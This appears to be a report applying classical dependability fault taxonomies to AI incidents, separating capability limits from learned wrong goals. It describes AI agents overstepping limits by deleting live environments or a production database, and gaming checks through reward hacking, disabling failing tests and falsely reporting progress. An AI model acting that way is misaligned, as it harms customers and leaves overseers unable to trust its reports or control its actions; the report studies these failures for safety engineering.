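# Fault taxonomies for AI incidents: telling misalignment from capability failure

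## Faults, errors and failures in classical dependability

A fault taxonomy sorts the causes of system failures into classes, so that investigators know what kind of repair a failure calls for. Dependability engineering, which studies when people can justifiably trust a computing system, has had such a taxonomy for decades. Engineers devised it for hardware and for programs that people write line by line. It is harder to apply to AI systems, because nobody writes the rules by which a trained model acts. But when an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer) does damage, its developer must still decide what to repair.

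An outage at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, led to a public dispute over that question. In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, went down for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*. Unnamed employees told the *Financial Times* that Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, had deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) reports that it was running with its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected because of a human error. Amazon rejected the employees' account, blaming "misconfigured access controls", not AI, and said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or with a person working by hand.

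The two accounts agree on the facts but differ over which fact to call the cause, and the repair depends on that choice. Amazon tightened access. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* mentions mandatory peer review for access to production, the systems that serve real customers. If the model's readiness to delete a live environment was also part of the cause, peer review does not remove that readiness, and somebody would have to find out where it came from. The instruction may have been ambiguous, the training may have been poor, the model may have been unable to tell that the environment mattered, or it may have learned to pursue something other than what its users wanted.

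The vocabulary of faults, errors and failures took more than twenty years to settle. Two engineering bodies set up a joint committee on terminology in 1980, a first synthesis appeared in 1985, and a book in five languages followed in 1992. The fullest version is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published in 2004 by Avižienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr.

### Function, specification and service

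In the 2004 taxonomy, a system is anything that interacts with other things, such as a logic gate or a network of computers together with the people who run it. The things it interacts with are its environment, and the system boundary separates the two. A system consists of components, which are themselves systems, down to the level where the analyst sees no use in dividing them further.

A system's function is what people intend it to do. The functional specification is a description of that function, often written by someone other than those who wanted the system, and it may not match their intent exactly. Much of what follows depends on this distinction. The service is what the system does as its users perceive it, and a user may be a person or another machine. Service is correct when it implements the function, and a failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct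 service.

Failure is therefore judged against the system's function. A system can fail by departing from its specification, or by meeting a specification that describes the function badly. Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures defined this way "can be subjective and disputable", and that people may recognize one only afterwards, from the damage. Anybody could check a system against the written specification alone, but by that standard a machine that did something terrible and unforeseen would not have failed unless the specification forbade it. Judging failure by function is better, but it requires an investigator to establish what people wanted, which may be the hardest part of the job when an AI agent was working from a two-line request.

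### From fault to failure

In the taxonomy, fault, error and failure are successive links in a chain, though people often use the words almost interchangeably. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, and an error is the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure. In a billing program, for example, a wrong instruction in the code is a fault. When the program runs that instruction and stores a wrong total in memory, the total is an error. The failure occurs when the customer receives a wrong bill.

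A fault is active when it produces an error and dormant otherwise. An internal fault becomes active when the component that contains it receives a particular input, called the fault's activation pattern, and most internal faults alternate between the two states. Errors then spread through ordinary computation, as when a wrong total produces a wrong tax figure. Many errors never cause a failure. Another routine may overwrite the bad value before anything uses it, or the system may hold a second, correct copy. A program can therefore run for a long time without failing and still contain many faults. *Threats to dependability*, a set of University of Pisa lecture slides on the taxonomy, notes that testing can reveal faults but cannot show that a program has none.

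When a component fails, its failure is a fault for the larger system that contains it, and an external fault for any neighboring system that relies on its service. What counts as a fault and what counts as a failure thus depends on where the investigator draws the boundary. If the employees' account of the Amazon outage is right, the deletion is a failure of Kiro's service when the boundary is drawn around Kiro, and an external fault when it is drawn around Cost Explorer. That fault came in through a maintainer's access (the taxonomy explicitly allows administrators and maintainers to be "humans or other systems"). The overly wide permissions are then what Avižienis and colleagues call a vulnerability, an internal fault that enables an external fault to do harm. External faults of this sort usually require an existing vulnerability. "User error or AI?" is therefore a poor question, because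 on the employees' account the outage required both. Avižienis and colleagues remark that later examination often traces system failures to several coexisting faults.

A fault is solid if an engineer can reproduce its activation at will, and elusive otherwise. Most of the development faults that survive in large software are elusive, because they become active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. This makes it hard for an investigator to confirm a suspected cause, since the obvious way to do so is to recreate the conditions and see whether the fault activates again.

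The definition calls a fault the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, rather than simply the cause, because every cause has a cause of its own. A program fails because an instruction is wrong, the instruction is wrong because a programmer made a mistake, and the programmer's mistake has a cause too. In an earlier report, *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, Avižienis, Laprie and Randell explain that the concept of a fault "serves to stop recursion". Where to stop depends on who is investigating. A repair shop only needs to find the dead chip, while a semiconductor physicist wants to know why it died. Identifying a fault is in this sense a judgment, which can be wrong or stop too early. Amazon stopped at a misconfigured role, which is a legitimate place to stop for someone who manages permissions but a strange one for someone who trains coding agents.

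### Eight viewpoints, 31 classes

The taxonomy classifies each fault from eight viewpoints, each with two possible values. The glosses below mostly follow the Pisa slides.

| Viewpoint | Values | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of creation or occurrence | Development / operational | Whether the fault arose while people were building or maintaining the system, or while it was delivering service |
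| System boundaries | Internal / external | Whether the fault originated inside the system or came in from its environment |
| Phenomenological cause | Natural / human-made | Whether a natural process produced the fault without human participation |
| Dimension | Hardware / software | Whether the fault affects the equipment, or the programs and data |
| Objective | Malicious / non-malicious | Whether a person introduced the fault in order to do harm |
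| Intent | Deliberate / non-deliberate | Whether the fault came from a decision, or from an action whose author was unaware of it |
| Capability | Accidental / incompetence | Whether the fault was an inadvertent slip, or came from a lack of professional competence |
| Persistence | Permanent / transient | Whether the fault stays until someone corrects it, or goes away by itself |

Eight two-way choices give 2⁸ = 256 combinations, but Avižienis and colleagues find only 31 of them likely. Most of the others drop out because some choices do not apply to some faults. For example, 128 of the combinations are natural faults, and a natural cause such as a cosmic ray has no objective, intent or competence. Removing those three choices leaves 16 combinations, and because all natural faults are hardware faults, only eight remain. These differ in phase, boundary and persistence. The only natural fault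 on the list from the development phase is the production defect, which is internal and permanent. Together with the four operational faults (internal or external, permanent or transient), this makes five natural faults.

The other 26 are human-made, of which 20 are non-malicious and six are malicious. The taxonomy doesn't classify the malicious ones by intent or competence, since sabotage is deliberate by nature. The total of 31 includes only what the four engineers thought plausible, and they say that others may find more.

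A full description of a fault combines several attributes, such as when it arose and whether it was malicious. An exploit, a script with which an intruder attacks a weakness in a program, is an operational, external, human-made, malicious software fault. The weakness itself is typically a development fault in the software, and is internal, human-made, non-malicious, non-deliberate and permanent. In an example from the 2004 paper, someone heats a memory chip with a hairdryer to get past a computer's security, which is an external, human-made, malicious hardware fault.

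The earlier report by Avižienis and colleagues had six criteria for classifying faults. The 2004 version reached eight by splitting up the old criterion of intent and adding capability. A few years later Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, regrouped them, separating a fault's origin (when, where and through whom it arose) from its manifestation (whether it shows up in hardware or software, whether it is permanent or temporary, and so on). Its developers kept changing the scheme when it lacked a distinction they needed, which is some encouragement for adapting it to machine learning.

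### Mistakes, bad decisions and incompetence

Three of the viewpoints (objective, intent and capability) concern only the people behind a fault. The first division, by objective, separates malicious faults from non-malicious ones. Malicious faults include logic bombs and Trojan horses planted in a system, and attempts to break in from outside. Non-malicious faults include everything else that people do wrong, whether they take a wrong action (a commission fault) or fail to act (an omission fault).

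The next criterion is intent. A non-deliberate fault is a mistake, something the developer or operator did without being aware of it, such as typing the wrong variable name. A deliberate fault is a bad decision, made knowingly but without meaning harm. During development, such decisions are usually trade-offs, such as leaving out a check because it slows the program down or costs money. During operation, they are often improvisations, as when an operator facing an unforeseen situation knowingly breaks a procedure without realizing what will follow. Deliberate faults often look like reasonable choices until the system fails.

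The last criterion in the taxonomy is capability, which here means human competence rather than what an AI model is able to do. A mistake or a bad decision can be accidental, meaning that it might happen to any qualified person, or it can come from someone who lacked the competence for the job. The four engineers added this criterion because they thought a complete taxonomy should not conceal incompetence behind the word "accident". An engineer with a checklist cannot settle which it was, so Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Dependability and its Threats*, leave the question to the professional judgment of a board of inquiry or to a court. Organizations can be incompetent too. The example in the 2004 paper is AAS, a planned replacement for the aging air traffic control systems of the United States, which wasted $1.5 billion and never entered service.

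The slides of Avizienis and colleagues give rough shares of the failures caused by different non-malicious faults. In computer systems such as transaction processors and back-end servers, development faults account for about 60% of failures and human-made interaction faults (mostly operators' mistakes) for about 20%. In larger controlled systems, such as airliners and the telephone network, human interaction accounts for more failures (40–50%) than development (15–20%). However, according to a footnote, root analysis shows that operators' mistakes can often be traced to development faults. For example, a confusing control panel causes "human error" for as long as it stays in use, and an investigator who looks no further than the operator will keep blaming operators for a design fault.

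### One lift, two faults

An invented example shows the difference between the two routes to failure. A lift in an office building has a controller with a fire mode. Its function, meaning what the owners want from it, is to take passengers to a safe floor during a fire and let them out. When a bin catches fire in the lobby, the alarm sounds and the lift takes four people down to the ground floor, where the doors open onto smoke.

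In the first version of the story, the specification is sound. On an alarm, the lift must go to the ground floor, unless the smoke detector there has triggered, in which case it must go to the first floor. The programmer typed 1 as the number of the ground-floor detector, but this building numbers its detectors from 0, and detector 1 is on the first floor. The fault is the wrong digit in the code. It lay dormant for six years because every fire drill began with smoke on an upper floor, when the ground floor is the right destination. Its activation pattern is smoke on the ground floor with clear air on the first floor. The program then checks detector 1 and stores "ground floor clear" in memory, which is an error. The error spreads to the variable that holds the destination, then to the motor, and the service has failed when the doors open on the ground floor. This failure is in turn a fault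 in the building's evacuation plan, which relies on the lift.

In the second version, the programmer made no mistakes. The specification requires the car to respond to any alarm by going to the ground floor and opening its doors. Whoever wrote it was thinking of fires upstairs and left out the exception for a fire on the ground floor. The code matches the specification exactly, and the lift has passed every test derived from it, but when the ground floor is on fire, passengers still step out into smoke. The lift has failed while meeting its specification, and the fault is the omission in that specification.

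The two mornings look the same to a passenger, and the eight viewpoints do not separate the faults either. Both faults arose in development, both are internal, human-made, non-malicious and permanent, both concern software, and both may well be honest mistakes. (If the specifier had thought of lobby fires and left out the extra wiring to save money, the omission would be deliberate.) Telling the faults apart requires comparing what the lift did, what the specification required and what the owners wanted. The repairs also differ. Correcting a digit fixes the first lift, but a developer who searches the second lift's code for a bug will find none.

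Real control systems fail in the second way quite often. O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the book *What Went Wrong?*, describes a plant where an alarm was meant to sound if the water supply for firefighting became unavailable. The designers had it measure pressure. When someone shut off the supply by mistake, water trapped in the pipe kept the pressure up, so the alarm stayed silent even though the instrument could detect low pressure. The British Health and Safety Executive (HSE) collected such cases in *Out of control* (2003), whose analysis dates from the first edition of 1995. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the primary cause was inadequate specification in 44% of the 34 incidents, changes after commissioning in 20%, and design and implementation in 15%. The sample is small, and naming one primary cause for each incident takes the sort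 of judgment that "adjudged" refers to. Still, about 15 cases of bad specification against about five of bad design and implementation is a wide gap.

### The class of a fault decides the remedy

Avižienis and colleagues group the means of defending against faults into four categories. Fault prevention keeps faults from arising or getting into the system. Fault tolerance avoids service failures when faults are present. Fault removal reduces the number and severity of faults, before the system enters service and during use. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults there are, how many more to expect, and their likely consequences.

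The practical reason for classifying faults is that the class determines which of these will work. The University of Pisa slides give simple examples. A battery lets a system tolerate a short power cut, and a retry lets it tolerate a dropped connection, because both faults are transient. A permanent fault calls for a spare component. Good materials and cooling help prevent natural faults but not human-made ones, which call for rigorous development and testing.

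Engineers usually tolerate hardware faults by running the same computation on several identical machines, assuming they will not break at the same moment. This is useless against a solid development fault in software, since identical copies contain the same fault. A second controller of the same make would also have sent the lift to the lobby. The classical answer is design diversity, in which separate teams write separate programs for the same function and the system compares the results. This would probably have saved the passengers in the first lift, because a second programmer is unlikely to mistype the same digit. It would not have helped in the second lift, because two teams working from the same defective specification would have produced the same wrong result.

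Fault removal can also miss faults in the specification. Testers decide whether a test has passed by comparing the result with a reference, which for development faults is generally the specification. Checking the specification itself is a separate activity, called validation, and requires going back to what people wanted. At Amazon, peer review can prevent configuration faults and lets the company tolerate an agent's destructive commands by catching them before they run, but it doesn't remove faults from the agent.

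### Training, reward and goals

In ordinary software, a faulty line of code has an author, a date and a place in a file. A machine-learning model also has code, but its behavior depends mostly on its parameters, a very large collection of numbers set during training rather than chosen by a programmer. A training program repeatedly runs the model on examples or tasks, scores the result, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have scored better. Developers choose the data, tasks and scoring, but not what the model learns from them, and they cannot read the finished parameters as they would read source code.

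In reinforcement learning, the model acts, perhaps by making moves in a game or writing a program, and receives a number, called a reward, that represents how well it did. Training then makes the kinds of action that earned high rewards more likely. The reward may be the points in the game, the share of automatic tests that the program passed, or another model's verdict. In every case it stands in for what the developers wanted. It therefore serves as a specification, and it can omit requirements just as the lift's specification could.

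A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous amount of writing. Further training, much of it now reinforcement learning, makes it follow instructions and solve problems. Developers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the output, and the model continues from there until the task is done. Kiro is one such agent. The damage an agent can do depends on its permissions as well as on the model.

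Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means scoring well on a reward or test without doing the task its designers wanted to measure. It resembles the second lift's fault, except that training searches for behavior that scores well and so tends to find gaps in the reward, whereas the lift's fault was exposed only by a fire. In goal misgeneralization, a model trained on a correct reward competently pursues a different goal in new situations. The lift example has no parallel to this, because the specification is correct and no one entered a wrong digit. "Goal" here means a stable tendency, acquired in training, to bring about some outcome, and does not imply consciousness.

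Misalignment means that the model could do the intended thing and could tell that it was intended, but did something else. A model that could not have done the intended thing in that situation has a capability limit, which calls for a different repair. The eight viewpoints, however, put a capability limit and a wrong learned goal in the same class, because they describe the people who made the model rather than what the model can do or tends to do.

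## Adding learned goals to the fault classes

Suppose the building's owners replace the lift's hand-written controller with a trained model. It receives camera images of each landing and picks a floor when the fire alarm sounds. Its developers trained it in a simulator with a well-specified reward, given whenever everyone got out on a smoke-free floor. Then a bin catches fire in the lobby, and the doors again open onto smoke.

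One possible explanation is that the model cannot detect thin grey smoke against a grey stone floor, which is a capability limit. It could not tell the lobby from a safe landing, so it had no way of doing better. Another is that the model learned the wrong goal because every simulated fire began upstairs. Going to a smoke-free floor and going to the ground floor then always earned the same reward, and training happened to produce a model that heads for the ground floor. In this case, the camera picture is clear, the network registers the smoke, and the model could have reached the first floor.

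The eight viewpoints do not separate these faults. Both arose in development and are internal to the controller. Both are human-made, because people built the simulator and ran the training, and both are software faults, because the parameters are data. Nobody meant harm or knowingly chose either fault, and both will remain until somebody retrains the model. The remaining viewpoint, capability, concerns the developers' competence, and a board of inquiry could find them competent or incompetent in either version. Avižienis and colleagues put ordinary security flaws in the same class, so it includes a programmer's slip, a blind spot and a wrong goal.

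The distinction matters because the two faults need different repairs. Wiring a lobby smoke detector into the controller would protect passengers of the model with the blind spot, but not those of the other model, which already detects the smoke. That model needs training on simulated lobby fires, where going to the ground floor is no longer rewarded.

The four engineers partly anticipated this in 2004, when they wrote that some challenges would come unexpectedly, perhaps as "emergent properties" like those of HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But they didn't include a fault class for behavior like HAL's.

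### Insufficiencies in cars

Car makers needed an answer early because they were putting learned components into products that can kill people. Their main safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, meaning failures to do what the designers intended or behavior they did not intend. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that the standard implicitly assumes a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent.

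Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, asked whether that standard could accommodate machine learning. They accepted that some faults are specific to machine learning, such as a bad training set, learning algorithm or network layout, but they did not see the resulting failures as new. In their view, a fault in a learned component can only raise its error rate, and the component then gives an incorrect output for some input, as most faulty software does.

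They applied the same reasoning to reward hacking. In their example, a self-driving car that loses reward for driving too close to others learns to exploit weaknesses in its own sensors so that it cannot "see" how close it is. They wrote that such hazards may be unique to machine learning but "can be traced to faults" and so fit the standard. They are right, and the faulty reward is worth repairing, but tracing the hazard to the reward leaves out the model, which still has the tendency after somebody corrects the reward. A car that judges distances badly and a car that blinds itself both produce incorrect outputs for some inputs, so an engineer can't distinguish them by error rate alone.

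A later standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without any malfunction. Koopman and Widen divide its central term, "functional insufficiency", into two parts. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the requirements. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behavior under some triggering condition. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives the example of an obstacle detector that misses too many obstacles. The triggering condition is the combination of circumstances that brings out the dangerous output, so it corresponds to the activation pattern in the 2004 taxonomy. Koopman and Widen describe an accident that fits this well, in which a robotaxi behind a long articulated bus tracked the front half, ignored the back half and drove into it.

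The standard's drafters declined to treat these insufficiencies as faults in the sense of ISO 26262, because they require different measures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes the drawback that engineers must keep two frameworks consistent. Still, the new category accounts for many of the problems seen in testing. *The Safety Shell* (2023) cites an investigation of disengagements, occasions when an automated system stops driving during a supervised test. The investigation attributed 14% of them to a fault and 69% to a functional insufficiency.

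ISO 21448 therefore has categories for bad specifications and capability limits, but not for a car that could do the right thing, had a sound specification and learned to do something else. An engineer could classify that car under performance insufficiency, but would then be applying the phrase "limitation of the technical capability" to a system that has the capability. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists two later additions to this family of standards, ISO/PAS 8800:2024, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and ISO/TS 5083:2025, on the design and validation of automated driving systems. Koopman and Widen expected the standards then in preparation to adopt some or all of the terms of ISO 26262, and possibly those of ISO 21448.

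### Burton's causal chain

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) comes closest to a direct translation of the 2004 taxonomy. In its account, a cause in the training data or the model's architecture leaves an insufficiency in the trained model. When an input later triggers that insufficiency, the model produces an erroneous output. Most systems then check or correct such outputs, for example by comparing them with a redundant calculation, and a failure occurs only if the error gets past this step and leads to an unsafe action.

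Burton also states what it means for the model to be safe. Let *A(i)* mean that an input *i* satisfies the assumptions about operating conditions, and let *G(i, M(i))* mean that the system's output for that input satisfies the required guarantees. The ideal is

∀*i*: *A(i)* ⇒ *G(i, M(i))*

or in words, whenever the conditions hold, the output is acceptable. Nobody can prove this for every possible street scene, so engineers estimate a failure rate instead:

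λ = (number of inputs where *A* holds and *G* does not) / (number of inputs where *A* holds)

They accept the system if 1 − λ exceeds an agreed threshold. If a detector misses four pedestrians in 1,000 daylight scenes, for instance, λ is 0.004. The detector passes at a threshold of 0.99 and fails at 0.999.

The estimate depends on the choice of scenes, as Burton stresses, because failures are not spread evenly over the inputs. For the trained lift, a test on 1,000 fires that start upstairs gives a λ of zero for either model, because a blind spot for lobby smoke and a fixation on the ground floor are harmless there. Both models fail on lobby fires, but λ doesn't distinguish the two faults because the formula counts failures regardless of cause.

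Some of the causes on Burton's list are familiar from research on misaligned AI, including a shift between training and operating conditions and a lack of scalable oversight, meaning that people cannot check enough of what the model does. Such causes might produce a learned goal, but the list of effects doesn't include one, unless "insufficiency" is meant to cover it. The omission is understandable because Burton had supervised learning in mind, where a model learns from labeled examples. There is little reason to ask what outcome a pedestrian detector, for example, is pursuing. Burton expected the scheme to carry over to reinforcement learning with some adaptation, which would need to include adding a class for learned goals.

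### "Alignment" as a requirement

Two other works use the word "alignment", but neither uses it to separate a wrong goal from an inability. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects that AI developers confuse alignment with safety. To a safety engineer, a system's alignment with human values is a kind of requirement, a statement of what stakeholders need. Safety means preventing harm, including harm from a system that does exactly what its stakeholders asked. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a self-driving car is required to get into the right lane for a turn. It could do that and still cause a crash, so the matching safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if that would force other road users to brake, accelerate or swerve by more than a set amount.

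This is a useful warning against treating "the model was aligned" as the end of an investigation. But if alignment is a requirement, then a model that cannot meet it and a model that pursues something else have both simply missed a requirement. Khlaaf does supply the reason for wanting a further class: the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns, but not what it will learn. (Readers who compare the two texts should know that Khlaaf takes definitions from another standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which a fault is the manifestation of an error. In the 2004 taxonomy it is the cause of one.)

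Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, propose a framework called REAL, which treats each failure as evidence about the requirements. It rests on an older formula from requirements engineering:

*D*, *S* ⊨ *R*

Here *D* is a set of assumptions about the world, *S* is the specification of the machine and *R* is what people require. The formula means that if the assumptions hold and the machine meets its specification, the requirements are satisfied. For a learning system, *S* includes the training data, the model, its decision thresholds and the control logic around it. A failure in a realistic situation is a counterexample to the formula. It shows that the assumptions were incomplete, the requirements were vague or unrealistic, or *S* failed. Developers can then repair the data, the model, the surrounding system or the requirements.

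Bennaceur and colleagues tried this on a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians but consistently failed to detect children. Swapping in a larger detection model raised the accuracy score from 0.47 to 0.55, but the larger model took 28% longer per image, and at short range the car braked too late. Further training on 1,000 examples of child pedestrians cut collisions in the previously failing scenarios from 100% to zero in normal weather, while 50 examples made almost no difference. Changing the surrounding system so that the car began to brake gently at 30% confidence also worked, reducing child collisions to two in 25 runs without retraining.

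This is decent evidence, from one simulated system, that it is useful to ask which layer to repair. But the framework does not distinguish the two kinds of model fault, because any such mismatch between requirements, assumptions and behavior counts as "misalignment". By this definition, a detector that cannot recognize a small child is misaligned, even though nothing in it tends toward any outcome other than detecting pedestrians. A successful repair also doesn't generally show which kind of fault the model had, because more and better training data can correct a blind spot but also a wrong goal, as it would in the lift.

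### Wrong decisions by agents

Researchers who study language-model systems have also adopted the classical vocabulary. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reviews 160 papers and code repositories using the 2004 definition of failure. For AI services, it lists faults in data, development, deployment and network transmission, plus external attacks. There are much larger collections, such as *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), which draws on 13,602 documented faults. But a small study that follows individual runs from start to finish is more useful for this report's question.

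Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent AI systems. For each run, an AI model (Claude) read the full record, identified the earliest fault that led to the failure, and classified it using a fixed list. A specification fault is a defect in the brief that the agent could not have known about. A fabrication is an invented fact, and an integration fault is an observation that the agent misread or dropped. Other kinds cover tools, the environment and handoffs between agents. The remaining kind, "decision", is a wrong choice made despite adequate information.

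Wang and colleagues' running example shows that the label "decision" can cover both a capability failure and a learned goal. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of searching the directory for Alex, sent the question to somebody else and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Wang and colleagues place the origin of the failure at the step where the agent chose to rename the account. The agent may have been unable to work out how to find a person in a chat program, or it may have learned to make a step look complete because training rewarded that.

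The rest of their findings have the same ambiguity. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent may ignore evidence because it cannot connect the evidence to the task, or because it tends to press on. Wang and colleagues also estimate that restoring the agent's state to a point before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again, because restoring a checkpoint removes neither a capability limit nor a learned goal.

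### Two ways to extend the taxonomy

One way to close the gap is to keep objective, intent and capability as questions about people, and to add a ninth viewpoint for what is wrong in the trained model. Two classifications already treat intent as a question about people, though neither adds a viewpoint for the model. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) calls a failure intentional only if an adversary attacks the system, and lists reward hacking as unintended. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) grades failures by degree of human intent, as accidental, negligent, intentional or malicious.

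The two schemes disagree about Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and turned racist within hours. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite it as an example of a poisoning attack, which makes it intentional, while Scott and Yampolskiy code it as accidental. Both labels are defensible, since users fed Tay the abuse and its developers did not want Tay to learn it. The label depends on whose intent an investigator asks about, and neither label describes what Tay had become. A ninth viewpoint would describe that, and it would spare the investigator from deciding whether a model can intend anything. But establishing the nature of a model fault usually takes experiments, while an investigator can often determine the other viewpoints from a project's records.

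The alternative is to treat the model as an actor inside a larger system and classify its actions as the taxonomy classifies an operator's, by whether they were deliberate, incompetent or malicious. The 2004 text partly supports this. It uses the phrase "humans or other systems" for administrators, users and service providers, and its intruders may also be either. But it does not give such systems motives of their own. Among administrators, only "some authorized humans" may lack competence or have malicious objectives. The intruders include malicious software, but its malice presumably comes from whoever wrote it.

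*A Classification of Faults Covering the Human-Computer Interaction Loop* already extends the taxonomy to the inner workings of human operators. It separates the faults that put an operator into an erroneous state from the failures that follow. Applying the same distinction to a model would be a small formal step.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, judge an agent's conduct in roughly this way, though their subject is security. They ask whether the agent's overall objective is authorized and, separately, whether each action serves that objective. In one of their examples, a coding agent told to free up disk space deletes the production database. Its objective is still authorized, but the action exceeds it. In another, a support agent investigating one user's failed login starts changing the password rules for everyone in the organization, a new objective that nobody approved.

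These distinctions are good for deciding what an agent did wrong, but they do not show why. The coding agent may not have understood what was in the database, or it may have learned to finish jobs at any cost. Siu and colleagues do warn against confusing security with ability, citing a benchmark that counts agents as safe when they accept a malicious instruction but are too weak to carry it out.

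The human categories also fit models awkwardly. A coding agent might switch off a failing test to get a passing score, while noting in its reasoning text that the program will break for customers. Neither class was designed for an actor that foresees harm without aiming to cause it, and carries on for the sake of another goal. One could add such a class, but an investigator would still have to decide what a model "realizes", and the chain of thought may not reflect what drives the action.

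The two extensions describe adjacent steps in the same causal chain. Treating the model as an actor describes the act, and the ninth viewpoint describes the defect behind it. If an agent deletes a hospital's files, the hospital mostly needs to know about the act, while the agent's developer needs to know about the defect to repair the model.

### Origin and nature

The cases that follow are classified using a working scheme put together for that purpose, which none of these works contains. The scheme attributes intent only to people, and it records the origin and nature of each fault. The origin is where the fault entered, which can be in the specification, in training or in operation. The nature is what is wrong in the trained model, which can be a capability limit, a learned goal or nothing.

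| Origin | Capability limit | Learned goal | Nothing wrong in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The requirements never mention children, so nobody collects pictures of them and the detector misses them | The reward pays for passing tests, and the model learns to make tests pass by any means | A user names the wrong folder, and the agent deletes it as told |
| Training | The requirements mention children, but the training pictures hardly include any | Every simulated fire starts upstairs, and the lift learns to head for the ground floor | Empty, since a training fault that leaves the model sound causes no failure in service |
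| Operation | An operator sends a car into fog that its developers had ruled out | A chatbot that goes on learning in service picks up a tendency from hostile users | A server fault garbles the answers of a sound model |

A failure counts as a specification fault, rather than a training fault, if a model that perfectly satisfied the stated reward, test or instruction would still have failed. Without this rule, almost any failure can look like a gap in the specification afterwards. A lift that always earned its reward would have let people out on a smoke-free floor, so the reward was sound and the fault lies in the simulated fires chosen for training. A coding model could earn a perfect score by tampering with the tests, so the fault lies in its reward.

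Each fault in an incident gets its own entry. Amazon's account of the Cost Explorer outage supports one entry, an operating fault with nothing wrong in the model. The employees' account allows a second, for Kiro's readiness to delete a live environment, but doesn't show whether that came from a capability limit or a learned goal. A model can have both, and an agent with a bad goal and little skill may do no damage for a long time, until its developers make it more capable.

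"Learned goal" is a wider term than "misalignment", which requires that the model could tell what people intended. A lift controller can learn the wrong goal even if it has no representation of its owners' wishes. That requirement is easier to meet for a language model that can restate its instructions correctly, but it still needs to be established.

The four causes often proposed for AI incidents (a bad specification, flawed training, a limit of capability and a wrong goal) may be successive links in one chain, although people often ask which one was to blame. The taxonomy's rule that the failure of one system is a fault in the next shows how they connect. The training process can be treated as a system whose service is to deliver a model that does what its developers want. A reward that omits a requirement is a fault in that system, and during training it produces errors in the form of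 high scores for unwanted behavior. When training ends with a model that has the wrong goal, the training process has failed, and its failure is a dormant fault in the product. The fault becomes active when the goal and the developers' intention call for different actions. The agent then forms a bad plan, which is an error, and carries it out, which is a failure. If the agent deletes a customer's files, for example, that failure is an external fault for the customer.

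An incident may therefore involve both faults, a bad reward that led to a wrong goal, and one repair may not be enough. Correcting the reward does not change a model already in service, and replacing or retraining that model without correcting the reward may produce the same goal again. Redundancy also has limits. Salay and colleagues recommend redundant pedestrian detectors built from different models and training sets, which is a sensible defense against a blind spot, but two models trained on the same faulty reward may learn to exploit it in the same way.

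### Models without a specification

An objection from Christian Kästner, who teaches software engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, would undermine the whole scheme. He argues that developers use machine learning largely because they cannot write down the rules for a task. A learned model then has no specification to violate, so it makes little sense to call a wrong prediction a bug.

The car engineers ran into the same difficulty. ISO 26262 assumes that developers specify each component's behavior fully and check every refinement against its specification. Salay and colleagues observe that a training set cannot replace the specification because it is necessarily incomplete. They add that some functions, such as recognizing a pedestrian, may be "inherently unspecifiable", since people learn what a pedestrian is partly from examples and could not reduce it to rules. Burton agrees that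 nobody can list the correct output for every input, except in trivial applications.

The taxonomy doesn't need a complete specification, because it defines failure by what people intended. Everyone can agree that a car that ran over a pedestrian has failed, even though nobody can define a pedestrian exactly. Partial specifications are also possible. Salay and colleagues suggest a rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall, which would filter out some false detections. Burton would have engineers state how far away and how well hidden a pedestrian may be, and how many missed detections in a row they will accept.

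The objection still applies to some extent to single errors. If everyone has agreed to a detector that misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and it misses one, it has failed in its function while meeting the agreed standard. Looking for a single fault behind that miss may be a waste of time. It makes more sense to classify recurring patterns, such as a tendency to miss children. Kästner's argument applies less to wrong goals, because the model often breaks a requirement that people can state in a sentence. "Do not edit the tests" and "do not delete the customer's database" are both good partial specifications. The argument is strongest for vague requests, when two reasonable people would disagree about what the user wanted. The investigator then has to decide what the intended function was before classifying anything.

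### Accidents without a faulty component

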